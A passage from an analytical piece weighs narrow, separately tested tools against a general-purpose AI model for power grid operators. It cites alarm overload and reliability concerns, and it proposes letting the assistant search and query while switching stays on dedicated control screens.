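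Duffy was describing only his department's plans, but the argument applies more widely. A tool with one function has a limited range of inputs and outputs, so a company can test it on the cases it will handle and know what an update can affect. SMART, which only supports traffic flow planning, is an example.

A narrow tool can also run without being asked. Anderson and colleagues report that transmission operators must assess the reliability of their grid every 30 minutes and in practice do so every five. That assessment can reveal a problem on line 9 while everyone is looking at line 14. An assistant that only answers questions would not report the problem until somebody asked about line 9. Anderson and colleagues also note that operators are sceptical of new technology and expect extreme consistency from their tools, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently if the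 operator words it differently.

However, a narrow tool can do more than provide information, although Duffy mentioned "narrow" and "information only" in the same remarks. A protective relay is about as narrow as a tool can be, and it acts without human approval. Form D is also narrow if it can open only one breaker. A rule that allowed only narrow tools would still leave the company to decide which types of work to automate and at what level.

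The best argument for a general-purpose assistant is that it could do work that narrow tools leave to the operator. The second NREL report estimates that operators manage an average of eight monitors each, plus large wall displays. During a severe winter storm in Texas in 2021, they may have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day, compared with about 1,000 normally. The report proposes a single display that selects relevant information based on the operator's question and the current alarms. Operators who now have to piece together an alarm list, a maintenance schedule and a 60-page procedure could instead get one answer that connects them.

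An assistant may also help with questions that no designer expected. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* quotes Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory as saying that operators today analyse only a few of the billions of possible scenarios. He proposes a model trained on grid data rather than text, but an assistant could make such a model easier to query. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) cites research in which assistants improved individual work and group collaboration, though its examples come from chess and programming.

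These advantages are hard to prove for the situations where they would matter most, because designers can't write a test for a question they did not expect. Operators also most need to notice a wrong answer when network conditions are unusual. A single display that selects the relevant information has the same weakness as the version of form A that hides lightly loaded lines, because the operator may not know what is missing.

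A reasonable compromise is to use the general-purpose assistant to search documents, find readings and start approved simulations, and to leave recommendations and switching to narrow tools that are tested separately. Operators keep much of the benefit of asking questions in one place, but they can't have the assistant carry out a switching action by typing "do it". To open breaker 7, for example, an operator still has to use the screen that controls it.
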